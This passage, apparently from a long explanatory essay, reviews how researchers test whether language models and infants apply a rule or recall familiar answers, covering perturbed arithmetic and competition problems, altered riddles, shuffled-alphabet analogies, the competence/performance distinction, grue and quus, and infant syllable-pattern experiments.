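The toy template's sums are also usually harder than those in the original question. It allows between 85 and 200 bouncy balls and between 100 and 500 toys in total, so it cannot produce the original question. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models make mistakes in additions of different lengths, then estimated how often each would get all three calculations in this problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges close to the original numbers. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama-3 8B, the difference was less than 1 point. These estimates cover a single template, which may not be typical.

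Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked the whole set and found that its numbers are systematically larger than those in the originals. They also reran the test on 20 of the openly available models. They matched each original question to its own new versions in the analysis, so that differences in difficulty between questions would not hide a real effect. Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the new versions. Gemma-7b, whose score had seemed to halve, got 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the new versions, which makes the earlier figure more suspect.

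When Długosz and colleagues adjusted for the size of the numbers, the drop remained significant for only four of the eight models. Larger numbers do not necessarily fully explain the other four drops. Before the adjustment, Gemma-2b's odds of answering a new version correctly were 0.42 times its odds on an original, and afterwards they were 0.49 times. The estimated drop barely shrank, but it became too uncertain to count as significant.

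The small model Phi-2 provides the best evidence that scores can drop even when a model still finds the method. It scored 60.0% on the original questions and 39.7% on the new versions. When Długosz and colleagues asked it to write a short program for each problem and let a computer do the arithmetic, it scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the new versions. Phi-2 could evidently set up the calculations about as well with new numbers, but often got them wrong when it had to do them itself.

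### Clauses that should not matter

Scores dropped much more when Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant clause to the problems, and chance cannot explain these drops. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama-3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Ivanova and colleagues agreed that all 25 models did significantly worse on these questions.

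A more recent experiment suggests that many such clauses are ambiguous. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports tests from March 2026 on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Since Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released these questions, the experimenters had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses. Accuracy fell by almost as much as in 2024. They then had GPT-5.5 judge whether each clause was irrelevant, and it accepted only 117 of 945. One rejected clause said that reviewers had later confirmed three of a player's baskets as two-pointers, which might well change the player's total. On the 117 accepted questions, the models' accuracy dropped by no more than 2 points, which could be chance.

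Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the same model, GPT-4o, so its recovery must come from the clauses. But the new clauses may differ from the originals, and the example of the small kiwis seems clear enough. Filtering the clauses with one language model may also remove those most likely to mislead other language models. Still, the result makes it doubtful that the 2024 drop measured an inability to reason, because a person might also assume that the questioner mentioned a number for a reason.

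Models used to do worse on school arithmetic problems when the names and numbers were changed, but that gap also appears to have closed. In 2024, o1-mini did as well on the changed versions as on the originals, and *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes such questions as too easy to challenge current models.

### Edits that break the method

If the original method still solves every rewritten problem, the test cannot show whether a learner would also use that method where it does not work. For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve doctoral students therefore wrote two new versions of each of 279 difficult problems from American high-school mathematics competitions, one that the original method still solves and one that it does not. They kept the edits as small as possible and made sure that both changed the answer.

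One original problem is to find the probability that three people, chosen at random from ten around a table, are sitting next to each other. There are 120 possible groups of three, and 10 of them are neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the method-breaking version, the three people give presentations in a set order, and the task is to find the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. Each of the 10 groups of neighbours qualifies in only two orders, those with the middle person second, so the answer is 20/720, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved this version in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of the ten failures, it reduced the problem to the original one and answered 1/12.

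| Model | Original | Method still works | Method no longer works |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

These models are also out of date. The drops in the last column are far too large to be chance, but they could have causes other than reliance on old methods. The students deliberately made many of the method-breaking versions harder, for example by raising the degree of a polynomial or using numbers too large for trial and error, so a learner with no memory of the originals would also do worse on them.

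The wrong answers are more informative than the scores. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors from each of two models, all on problems where the model had solved one of the easier versions. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memory of the original problem. With so few cases, the true shares could be much higher or lower, but the figures suggest that memory caused a substantial minority of the errors.

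The method-preserving edits exposed one clear case of memorisation, in an older model called MetaMath-13B. About three fifths of the original problems came from a public training set and the rest from the matching test set. MetaMath-13B solved 32.3% of the training problems but only 7.3% of their edited versions. On the test problems, it scored 5.2% before the edits and 7.8% after.

### Riddles with the trick removed

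An edit can make the familiar answer wrong without making the problem harder. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one original, two fathers and two sons go fishing, catch three fish and have one each, which is possible because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, so there are four people.

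The researchers gave all 60 items to nine models, ten times each, without an extended reasoning mode. They also had 100 people each answer three original and three altered riddles from the same set. The table includes four of the models.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
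| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models applied a trick reading that no longer fit. People, by contrast, often took the original riddles too literally. They still used a trick reading for 63.3% of the originals and only 11.6% of the altered versions, so they were not answering everything literally.

To test whether memorization caused the models' errors, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The two models that had memorized the most, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Differences in general ability would push both scores in the same direction,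 so the opposite effects are good evidence that the models were recalling answers. But memorization doesn't always lead to these errors, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still solved most of the altered ones.

The comparison with people is less reliable. Each person saw original and altered riddles in one session and could notice that some had no trick, whereas the models saw every item separately. Ending a question with "How is this possible?" also encourages readers to look for a trick, much as including an irrelevant clause encourages them to use it. Some official answers are also debatable. The answer key gives 25 December for "When is the end of Christmas?", although many churches celebrate Christmas into January.

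The study dates from June 2026, and newer models have since replaced most of those it tested. It shows that, at least without extended reasoning, a large gap remained on altered riddles after the gap on rewritten school arithmetic had closed.

### When a template becomes training data

A public template can lose its value as a test. The ranges in the toy template allow about 100 million questions, and a short program can answer each one. A developer who trains a model on a few thousand of them can teach it to subtract three numbers from a total whenever it sees this story. The model will then do well on versions with new numbers, because these are now an ordinary held-out test from the same source as the training data. This can happen by accident if a model's training text includes the website that hosts the templates. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates and the 5,000 questions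 generated from them.

They also trained Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 questions generated from 50 templates in a harder set, which adds one step to each problem. They then tested it on other templates. Its score rose slightly on new questions with one extra step and fell on questions with two extra steps. Training on the test templates would presumably raise the score more, without making the model any better at problems of a different form.

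Method-breaking items can leak in the same way. Fascendini and colleagues published all their altered riddles with the answers, so a future model could memorise that four fish means four people. Keeping the items secret avoids this but prevents other researchers from checking them, as happened with the irrelevant clauses. As a compromise, testers can publish the procedure for making the edits and use it to write new items after a model's training has ended. If they include both kinds of edit for each story, a model that has learned to expect one kind will fail on the other.

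## Failing the test while knowing the rule

A learner can know the intended rule and still fail a transformed version of the task. The table shows four ways a pupil who can double any number could get a changed question wrong.

| What went wrong | Question | Expected answer | Pupil's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not understand the change | Double 7 in base 9 | 15 | 14 |
| Slipped in an added step | The same, but the pupil works out 14 and then converts it wrongly | 15 | 16 |
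| Lacked a separate ability | Double the thirteenth number in a long list, where the pupil loses count and doubles the twelfth | 14 | 18 |
| Read the question differently | If 2 becomes 4, what does 7 become? | 14 | 9 |

A comprehension check might catch the first error but would probably miss the others. In the last row, the pupil added 2, which fits the example as well as doubling does.

### Competence and performance

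Linguists call what a speaker knows *competence* and what the speaker does with that knowledge *performance*, a distinction that goes back to Noam Chomsky. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers who compare people with machines need the same distinction. An English speaker may lose track of a long sentence with several nested clauses because it overloads memory. The same person will also fail to understand a sentence in Mandarin, but because they don't know the language.

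The distinction could excuse any failure, since a defender can always suppose that something got in the way. The excuse becomes testable when someone names the obstacle, removes it and tries again. Babies drop toys as if they did not expect them to fall, but they may have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed babies objects that either rested on a surface or floated in the air, the babies stared longer at the floating ones. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but no grammar, so the difference from human children seemed more likely to be real.

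Firestone describes three ways to do this with machines, using examples from image-recognition networks of the late 2010s:

- **Give the machine human limits.** Researchers could make a network mistake a cat for a dog by altering the picture too slightly for people to notice. When they put a model of the human retina in front of the networks, the alterations that still worked made the cat look more like a dog to people too.
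- **Give people the machine's limits.** Networks confidently labeled some meaningless patterns as objects such as a crossword puzzle. People who had to choose from the network's own labels agreed with it more often than chance. (A re-analysis in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* took issue with the statistics, but still found some agreement above chance.)
- **Fit the task to each.** People recognize an object from a small patch of a picture until the patch shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Networks seemed to decline gradually, but the experimenters had chosen the patches to suit people. With patches chosen to suit networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed too.

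Firestone accepts one difference between people and a group of nine networks as deep. The networks learned to tell whether one shape enclosed another, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and the researchers had ruled out sharpness of vision as the cause.

### Analogies with a shuffled alphabet

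If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave puzzles like this to GPT-3, a now-obsolete language model, and to 57 students. GPT-3 did better overall, mainly on the simplest puzzles, and the same kinds of puzzle tended to be hard for both. Webb and colleagues concluded that the model had developed an ability to reason by analogy without any training on such tasks.

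Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3's training data might have included similar puzzles from the internet. They shuffled the alphabet, gave the new order in the prompt, and widened the steps from one letter to two. GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six kinds of puzzle, while 121 students did about as well as on the originals. GPT-3's performance held up only on the other two kinds, removing a repeated letter and sorting, which don't require any new letters.

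Here is one of their puzzles. The new alphabet, written in groups of five letters with one left over, is

xylkw bfztn jrqah vgmuo pdics e.

If q a h v becomes q a h m, what does k w b f become? In this alphabet, m comes two places after v, so the last letter has moved on two places. Two places after f is t, and the expected answer is k w b t. Other answers would point to different mistakes:

| Answer | How a solver could reach it |
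|---|---|
| k w b t | Move the last letter on two places |
| k w b z | Move it on only one place |
| k w b h | Move it on two places in the ordinary alphabet |
| k w b m | Put m at the end, as in the example |

The second answer would come from a solver that had found the right kind of change but misjudged its size. The last answer comes from a simpler rule that also fits the example.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) changed the alphabet more gradually, reordering 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75.4% across all the alphabets, compared with 48.8% for GPT-3 and 45.2% for GPT-4. People's scores stayed fairly constant as the alphabet became stranger, while the models' scores fell. On the hardest puzzles, both people and models did badly with every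 alphabet, so those results are little evidence about the effect of shuffling.

### Is it a test of counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) argued in reply, in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, that the new puzzles require the solver to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, which depends on counting, and that language models were known to count badly. They tested this by giving GPT-4 a tool for writing and running programs. GPT-4 scored 21.7% without the tool, but with it did about as well as people. When they gave it the tool but told it not to run programs, it scored 22.5%, so the gain came from running programs. Writing out intermediate steps also helped, but much less.

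They also tested the suspected weakness separately by asking GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet. The letters were at most two places apart in either direction, and GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time.

In the puzzle above, GPT-4 used a program to find that the letters q a h v are in positions 13, 14, 15 and 16, and that the final m is in position 18. It then stated in words that the last letter moves forward two places. A second program added 2 to the position of f and looked up the letter at the new position. Webb and colleagues say the model used programs only to convert letters into positions, but here the second program also applied the rule. Finding the rule is the part of the puzzle that tests analogy, and the model did that itself.

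Lewis and Mitchell reject the claim that the puzzles require counting. A solver does not need to know that f is the seventh letter to see that t comes two places after it. Their comprehension checks partly support them, since GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous one at least 97% of the time, even when letters had moved. But to solve an analogy, a model must also recognise how far apart two letters are. GPT-4's 10.8% suggests that this was much harder for it than naming a neighbour, at least in a fully shuffled alphabet.

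Lewis and Mitchell's stronger evidence comes from another kind of puzzle, in which the solver completes a three-by-three grid of numbers. The missing entry is normally in the bottom right corner. They moved it to other positions, and separately replaced the digits with symbols.

| | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original grids | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| Symbols in place of digits | 70.4% | 79.2% |
| Missing entry moved | 77.1% | 47.7% |

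Poor counting cannot easily explain this drop, because moving the gap does not require counting through a shuffled alphabet, and GPT-4 correctly located the gap in all nine positions of a simple test grid. The drop might instead arise because GPT-4 had to answer at once. A model trained to continue text can fill a gap at the end by continuing the pattern, but to fill a gap anywhere else it must use entries that come after the gap.

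Webb and colleagues can still argue that GPT-4's low score on shuffled alphabets did not show that it was unable to find analogies. If it had only memorised familiar letter puzzles, a way to look up the letters' positions should not have helped so much. It had not memorised the shuffled puzzles either, since it did about equally well on a newly shuffled alphabet in Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), an earlier version of the reply with the same title.

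The critics can still maintain that GPT-4 alone could not reliably do what people did without a computer. The tool also turned an unfamiliar puzzle about letters into a familiar one about numbers, in which 13, 14, 15, 16 becomes 13, 14, 15, 18. Webb and colleagues correctly reply that people also solve unfamiliar problems by relating them to familiar ones. But the original claim was about GPT-3 without tools, and the later result for GPT-4 does not support it.

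The human scores were also less stable than Hodel and West's results suggest. According to Hodel and West, Webb had predicted that people would also find the changed puzzles harder, but the students they tested did not. In the experiments for the reply, however, Webb and colleagues found that people did much worse with steps of two than with steps of one. One possible reason for the difference is that Hodel and West had shown their students a solved example with the shuffled alphabet, while Webb and colleagues used an example without it.

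### When two answers fit

Some of these puzzles have more than one defensible answer. In the same shuffled alphabet, x k l y w becomes x y l k w. What does h r q a j become? The expected answer is j r q a h, which puts the letters in the order of that alphabet. But the example also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives h a q r j.

In the earlier version of their reply, Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-4 with the code tool made 50 errors on 120 puzzles, and that 23 of those errors fit a valid alternative rule. Accepting those answers would raise its score from 58% to 78%. In the published version, 38% of its errors fit such a rule.

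Answers that fit another rule should count for people as well as for GPT-4. In a sample of wrong answers, Lewis and Mitchell found that 39% of people's errors fit another rule, compared with 22% of GPT-4's. If those shares hold for all the errors on the simplest puzzles, accepting such answers would raise people's score from 75% to about 85% and GPT-4's from 45% to about 57%. The gap would hardly change, so different readings of the puzzles do not explain it.

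They may matter more for the newest results. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave the shuffled puzzles to five recent models, apparently without a code tool.

| Model | Steps of one | Steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, at high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
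| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in the earlier experiment averaged 51.5% with steps of two. GPT-4's failure was therefore not a lasting limit of language models, although these puzzles have been public long enough that newer models may have seen them in training.

With steps of two, Qwen3.8-27B scored only 3% on puzzles where the solver has to correct one misplaced letter, while GLM-5.3 scored 7% and Kimi-K3 48%. Without these puzzles, Qwen's score for steps of two would be about 75%. Long and colleagues think the models may have trouble finding and repairing the misplaced letter, but they note that accuracy alone cannot establish this. The models may instead have followed a different rule. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 with the code tool got all ten puzzles of this kind wrong, but all ten answers fit a valid alternative rule. For example, if x l w r t becomes x l w f t, a solver might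 conclude that the fourth letter should always become f. Long and colleagues marked only exact matches as correct, so we cannot tell from their scores which explanation is right.

### A melody in another key

Wu and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their altered-rule tasks. GPT-4 was worse at naming the notes of famous melodies when the key changed. A learner that stores a melody as a pattern of intervals can start the pattern in any key, so it should find the two versions about equally hard. But a learner can also recall the note in the usual key and then shift it to the new one, as musicians often do, which adds a step to the original task.

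Wu and colleagues add that using the longer method may itself suggest that a model is tied to the usual key, since it could have used the shorter method. This is a fair point about how the model stores melodies, but a musician who recalls a tune in C and then transposes it correctly knows both the tune and how to transpose, even if the extra step causes some mistakes.

They also admit that there may be no objective way to tell whether two versions are equally hard. Addition in base 11 involves one more digit than in base 10. Base 9 has one fewer, but its sums are longer on average. Their comprehension checks also test skills other than understanding. To test whether a model understands that positions in a list start at 1, they ask it to work out what a short program prints, so a model that understands the rule may still fail because it is bad at tracing the program.

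### People also reason worse when content conflicts with belief

Wu and colleagues suggest that people might also do worse under unfamiliar conditions when time is short, but could overcome this with enough time. Research on logic gives a more mixed picture. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, give two arguments of the same form:

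- Every student reads, and some readers write essays, so some students write essays.
- Every student reads, and some readers are professors, so some students are professors.

Neither conclusion follows, because the readers who write essays or are professors might not include any students. People often accept the first argument but accept the second much less often. In an earlier experiment by Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

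Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems and gave them to people and to several models that are now obsolete. Both people and models judged arguments more accurately when the logically correct answer matched common beliefs. On much simpler problems, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, both were usually right and belief made little difference. A conflict with belief seems to matter more when the reasoning is already hard.

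They also used a puzzle with four cards, showing D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other, and the solver must choose which cards to turn over to test it. The correct choices are D and 7, since only a D paired with something other than 3 would break the rule. Many people choose D and 3. They do better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". In the new experiment, people did no better than chance overall. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds, did better than chance on realistic rules but stayed close to chance on arbitrary ones. This is only weak evidence against Wu and colleagues' suggestion, since these people chose how long to spend and may have differed from the others in other ways.

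GPT-4's score on Wu and colleagues' logic task also fell when the premises contradicted common sense. The results for people make it hard to argue that a reasoner whose accuracy depends on content cannot be reasoning at all, because the same argument would apply to most people. They do not show that the drop in GPT-4's score is harmless. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree in both people and models.

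### Controls for difficulty

A tester can try to make the two versions equally difficult. Where that is impossible, the tester can make the changed version easier, as Blüml and colleagues did with Atari games, so that added difficulty cannot explain a failure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, distinguish an easier test from a purer one. Using smaller numbers in an arithmetic test makes the arithmetic easier. Removing a story wrapped around the sums leaves the arithmetic unchanged but removes the separate need to understand the story.

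One study compared two ways of testing models on the grid puzzles. The first required the model to write the answer, while the second checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong ones on a list. The models did better on the second test, and the gap was largest for small models and those with less training. The same pattern appeared in other tasks, including judgments of grammar. A demanding test can therefore exaggerate how much more a large model knows than a small one. Listing possible answers also carries a risk, because their wording may contain surface cues.

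Testing the added step separately shows how much of a drop it could explain. If a learner completes the original task with probability a and the extra step with probability s, and its errors are independent, it should do both with probability a × s. For GPT-4 and the melodies, a is 64.3%, its accuracy in the usual key, so s would have to be about 70% to explain the whole drop to 44.9% in other keys. If a separate test found that GPT-4 could transpose single notes 95% of the time, its expected score would be 61%, and about 16 points of the drop would need another explanation. The comprehension check does not measure s, because it covered only naming notes of the scale in the new key.

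The tester can also do the added step for the learner. In the alphabet puzzles, the tester could print each letter's position next to it. A model would no longer have to count, but it would still have to find the change and apply it without a program's help. This would have tested Webb and colleagues' explanation more cleanly than the code tool did.

A human baseline shows whether the changed items are reasonable for someone who understands them. Hodel and West used their students as a baseline, but warned against treating a comparison with people as proof that a model can or cannot reason. Adults would probably outscore children on these puzzles, but nobody would conclude that children cannot reason by analogy. The comparison is informative only if people and models get equivalent instructions and the same marking, and if the human scores come from real people. *The Comparative Psychology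 of Artificial Intelligence* calls judging machines against an inflated idea of what people can do "anthropofabulation". In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 with the code tool solved only half of the puzzles with steps of two, a score that would look poor without the human average of 51.5% for comparison.

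## Passing the test without the intended rule

A learner can fail a transformed version of a task despite knowing the rule, or pass without knowing it. However many versions a tester tries, logic guarantees that some other rule gives the same answers to all of them, but this does not show that a real learner follows such a rule.

### Grue and quus

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the point in the 1950s with an invented colour word. Choose a future date t, such as 1 January 2100. An object x is *grue* if and only if

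- someone observes x before t, and x is green, or
- nobody observes x before t, and x is blue.

An object can be grue without ever changing colour. Every emerald anyone has seen so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But for an emerald first dug up after t, the first generalisation implies that it will be green, and the second that it will be blue.

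Saul Kripke's example from 1982 uses arithmetic:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Suppose a person has never added a number as large as 57. All their past answers fit both addition and quus, but for 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. Kripke asked what makes it true that this person meant addition all along, while a tester only has to predict the next answer.

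Transformed versions do not remove the problem. An answer offset does not separate addition from quus, because 20 plus 30 plus 7 is 57 under both rules. An input offset separates them only if it raises a number to 57 or more. Raising 40 by 20 does this, but a learner using a version of quus that departs from addition only at 1,000 would still pass.

The same trick works against any set of tests. Let f be the intended rule, and let T contain every item that the tester uses, including all the shifted inputs. (A stated condition such as "in base 9" counts as part of the item.) Then define

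g(x) = f(x) if x is in T, and f(x) + 1 otherwise.

A learner that uses g passes every item in T and is wrong everywhere else. T stays finite however many items are added, so a rival rule like g still exists. Even with a limited range, the number of rivals can be enormous. If a tester checks 900 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 for being squarefree, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to answer for the other 100, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and only one of them is completely right.

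### Reasons to set rivals aside

Which of two rules is simpler to define can depend on which words a language treats as basic. Goodman had used this point to answer the kind of reply that favours addition over quus because the definition of quus needs a condition and two arbitrary numbers. Let *bleen* mean the reverse of grue: blue if someone observes it before t, and green otherwise. A speaker whose basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen" has to mention a date to define "green": an object is green if someone observes it before t and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen.

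We can choose a language and measure the length of each rule in it, but a different choice may reverse the order of two short rules. And what matters in a test is which rule is easy for the learner. In a chapter on how networks generalise, *Relations between Variables* (2003), the psychologist Gary Marcus gives an example with four training pairs:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
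| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |
| 1111 | ? |

People answer 1111 because they take the rule to be "copy the input". But the last digit of every training output is 0, so "copy the first three digits and write 0" fits just as well and gives 1110. Some neural networks answer 1110. If a network has a separate output unit for each digit, and training adjusts each unit's connections independently, the last unit learns only to stay off. The second rule can therefore be the natural one for a network, even though it seems contrived to a person.

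A second reply is that quus is implausible. A test doesn't change the odds between two rules that predict the same answers, so someone who started at a million to one against quus should still hold those odds afterward. These odds are reasonable for a person, since nothing we know about memory or schooling makes 57 special. For a machine, the reasonable odds depend on how it works. A program that stores each sum in eight binary digits adds correctly up to 255, then starts again from 0, so it gives 44 for 200 + 100. An engineer would look for this fault, though it might seem as fanciful as quus to someone who knew nothing about computers. The shortcut "add 22" for base-8 sums looks equally odd to someone who doesn't know how carrying produces it.

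The tester can also choose an item for which the intended rule and a particular rival give different answers. Asking for 68 + 57 separates addition from quus without assuming anything about simplicity. One item can eliminate a whole family of rivals. The right answer to 1,000,000 + 1,000,000 rules out every version of quus with a threshold of a million or less, since each gives 5. It doesn't rule out versions with higher thresholds or rules with isolated exceptions elsewhere. The tester also has to think of the rival first, as Spence did with his account of transposition.

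### Infants and "ga ti ga"

In 1999, Marcus and three colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants could learn a pattern and recognise it in new syllables. Each infant listened to three-syllable sentences for about two minutes. In the first experiment, some heard the pattern ABA, as in "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and others heard ABB, as in "ga ti ti". All then heard new syllables in both patterns, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". A light flashed beside the loudspeaker, and the researchers timed how long the infant looked at it. They expected infants to look longer when the pattern was unfamiliar.

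| Patterns | Explanation the design was meant to exclude | Average look, familiar pattern | Average look, other pattern | Infants who looked longer at the other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | Memory of particular syllables and their order | 6.3 s | 9.0 s | 15 of 16 |
| ABA and ABB, with different syllables | Sequences of sound features | 5.6 s | 7.35 s | 15 of 16 |
| AAB and ABB | Noticing only whether a syllable is immediately repeated | 6.4 s | 8.5 s | 16 of 16 |

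The second and third experiments each tested an alternative explanation that the earlier work had not ruled out. In the first experiment, for example, an infant might have learned that a sentence can start with a voiced consonant such as g, move to an unvoiced one such as t, and return to a voiced one, a pattern that "wo fe wo" also fits. Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants learn *algebraic rules*, such as "the first item is the same as the third", which apply whatever the items are. They contrasted these with statistics about particular syllables, such as how often "ti" follows "ga", which don't help when every syllable is new.

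Other rules still fit the results. An infant could pass all three experiments by noticing only whether the last two syllables match, which they do in ABB but not in ABA or AAB. Marcus later cited pilot data in which infants distinguished AAB from BAB, although the last two syllables differ in both. In *A review of computational models of basic rule learning*, Alhama and Zuidema add that loudness or pitch might have followed its own pattern. They also point out that the looking times show only that infants could tell the patterns apart, so it is still unknown whether an infant who hears "wo fe" expects "wo" next.

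A model by Frank and Tenenbaum, which Alhama and Zuidema review, quantifies the preference for one rule over another. In the model, a speaker picks at random from the sentences a rule allows, so each sentence the infant hears supports a rule more strongly if that rule allows fewer sentences. The ABA sentences in the first experiment used eight different syllables in total. "The first and third match" allows 8 × 8 = 64 sentences, and "any three syllables" allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512, so each sentence favours the matching rule by 8 to 1. Sixteen different sentences favour it by 8¹⁶ to 1, or about 280 trillion to 1.

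But by the same arithmetic, an even narrower rule, which allows only the sixteen sentences the infant heard, beats the matching rule by 4¹⁶ to 1, or about 4 billion to 1. The model avoids this conclusion because its designers chose which rules it compares, so the result still depends on a prior judgment of which rules are plausible. It is also unclear whether people choose between rules as the model does. In an experiment by Endress, people who had heard ABB patterns in speech preferred AAB patterns in speech to ABB patterns in monkey calls. Endress took this as evidence against the model, but Frank replied that people may simply prefer speech.

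### What the networks had been given

Marcus and colleagues had also tested a *simple recurrent network*, which reads a sequence one item at a time, keeps a copy of its previous internal state as a memory, and predicts the next item. The network could not tell the patterns apart when they were made of new syllables. Other researchers soon built networks that could, without writing an explicit ABA or ABB rule into them.

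Altmann and Dienes (1999), in *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants and Neural Networks*, added an extra layer to such a network and trained eight copies on ABA and eight on ABB. During the test, they froze some of the connections, let the others go on learning, and ran through each test sentence ten times. The networks' predictions were significantly closer to the actual next syllable when the sentence followed the trained pattern.

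Marcus objected to the repeated test sentences and to the outside mechanism that froze the connections. His best argument was a new test designed for this network. After training on ABA, the network learned the new sentence "wo fe wo" and then received either "fe wo fe" or "fe wo wo". A learner with the ABA rule should find "fe wo wo" more surprising. The network did worse on "fe wo fe", apparently because it had learned to predict "wo" in third place. Marcus did not yet know how infants would respond, but *Relations between Variables* reports that they looked longer at "fe wo wo". This is good evidence against that network as a model of infants, though other networks might pass the test.

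Seidenberg and Elman gave their network more help by first training it on 120 syllables to signal whether each syllable was the same as the one before. They then trained it to give a low output for ABA sentences and a high one for ABB sentences. When tested with new syllables, it gave outputs of 0.004 and 0.008 for the two ABA sentences and 0.853 and 0.622 for the two ABB sentences. Marcus replied that the rule came from the teacher, since whatever supplied the correct outputs in the first stage had to apply the rule "if x = y then 1, else 0" to every pair of syllables.

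Seidenberg and Elman (1999), in *Networks are not 'hidden rules'*, answered that a rule used to mark a learner's answers does not become part of the learner: "the bit is not a variable and the network is not a rule". They are right, and Alhama and Zuidema agree. But the infants heard only one pattern and nobody corrected them, so the network's success does not explain where an infant would get such feedback.

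The way Shultz represented the syllables helped his network. Each position in the sentence had one input unit, and each syllable was a number, such as 1 for "ga" and 3 for "li". Marcus pointed out that a connection with a strength of 1 copies any number it receives, so a unit of this kind already works like the x in an equation. But Vilcu and Hadley later found that the network did not copy its inputs and that it failed on syllables whose numbers lay outside the training range, so it had passed the original test with something less general than the rule.

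Marcus surveyed the competing models and concluded that the successful ones all contained an operation that applies to every possible item. Seidenberg and Elman complained that he was stretching the word "rule" to cover whatever worked. Dominey and Ramus provided better evidence for his view by comparing two versions of one network. Only the version with a short-term memory and a component that checked for repeated syllables reproduced the infants' behaviour.

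Taken at face value, the infants' results support the claim that infants notice when syllables are the same, even if the syllables are new. We can't tell from them whether the infant brain does this with variables, a built-in repetition detector, or connections shaped by earlier experience of speech. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *The developmental cognitive mechanism of learning algebraic rules*, still call for research to establish what this kind of learning is.

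The results are less secure than the debate assumed. Alhama and Zuidema mention difficulties in replicating them, including null results with other syllables. Geambașu, van Renswoude and colleagues tried to repeat the experiment closely in *Rule learning in infants in the speech and general auditory domains*. Geambașu later led a larger replication, with 96 infants in four laboratories, which found no difference in looking time between the familiar and unfamiliar patterns.

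### Greatest common divisors and trailing digits

Researchers can sometimes identify exactly which substitute rule a trained network uses. The *greatest common divisor*, or GCD, of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both, so the GCD of 45 and 75 is 15. In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small transformers to find the GCD of two numbers up to a million, given as strings of digits. These networks were trained only for this task, so the results do not measure what current language models can do.

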